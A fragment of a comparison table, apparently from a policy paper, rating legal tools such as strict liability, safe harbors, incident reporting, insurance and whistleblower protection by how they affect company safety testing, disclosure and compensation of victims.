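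| Strict liability | Yes, unless punitive damages or problems of proof are large | Yes | Little | Yes, if the victim can prove the cause and the company can pay |
| Safe harbor for meeting a standard | Up to the standard | No, unless the standard keeps changing | Only if disclosure is a condition | Less, unless there is a fund |
| Privilege for self-criticism | Perhaps | Perhaps, through franker discussion | More inside the company, less in court | Less |
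| Confidential incident reports | Little | Indirect, by revealing new dangers | Yes, to the body that collects them | Little effect |
| Lower fines for self-reporting | Yes, if inspections are likely | Little, since companies report mostly minor faults | Yes, to the regulator | Little effect |
| Protection for choosing to look | Yes, where looking creates new duties | Little | Little | Less if the protection is as broad as Section 230 |
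| Insurance | Yes, if insurers ask for tests | Yes, if scores predict losses | Yes, to the insurer | Yes, up to the policy limit |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, because cancelled tests may come out | Some, by exposing token tests | Yes | Indirect, through better evidence |
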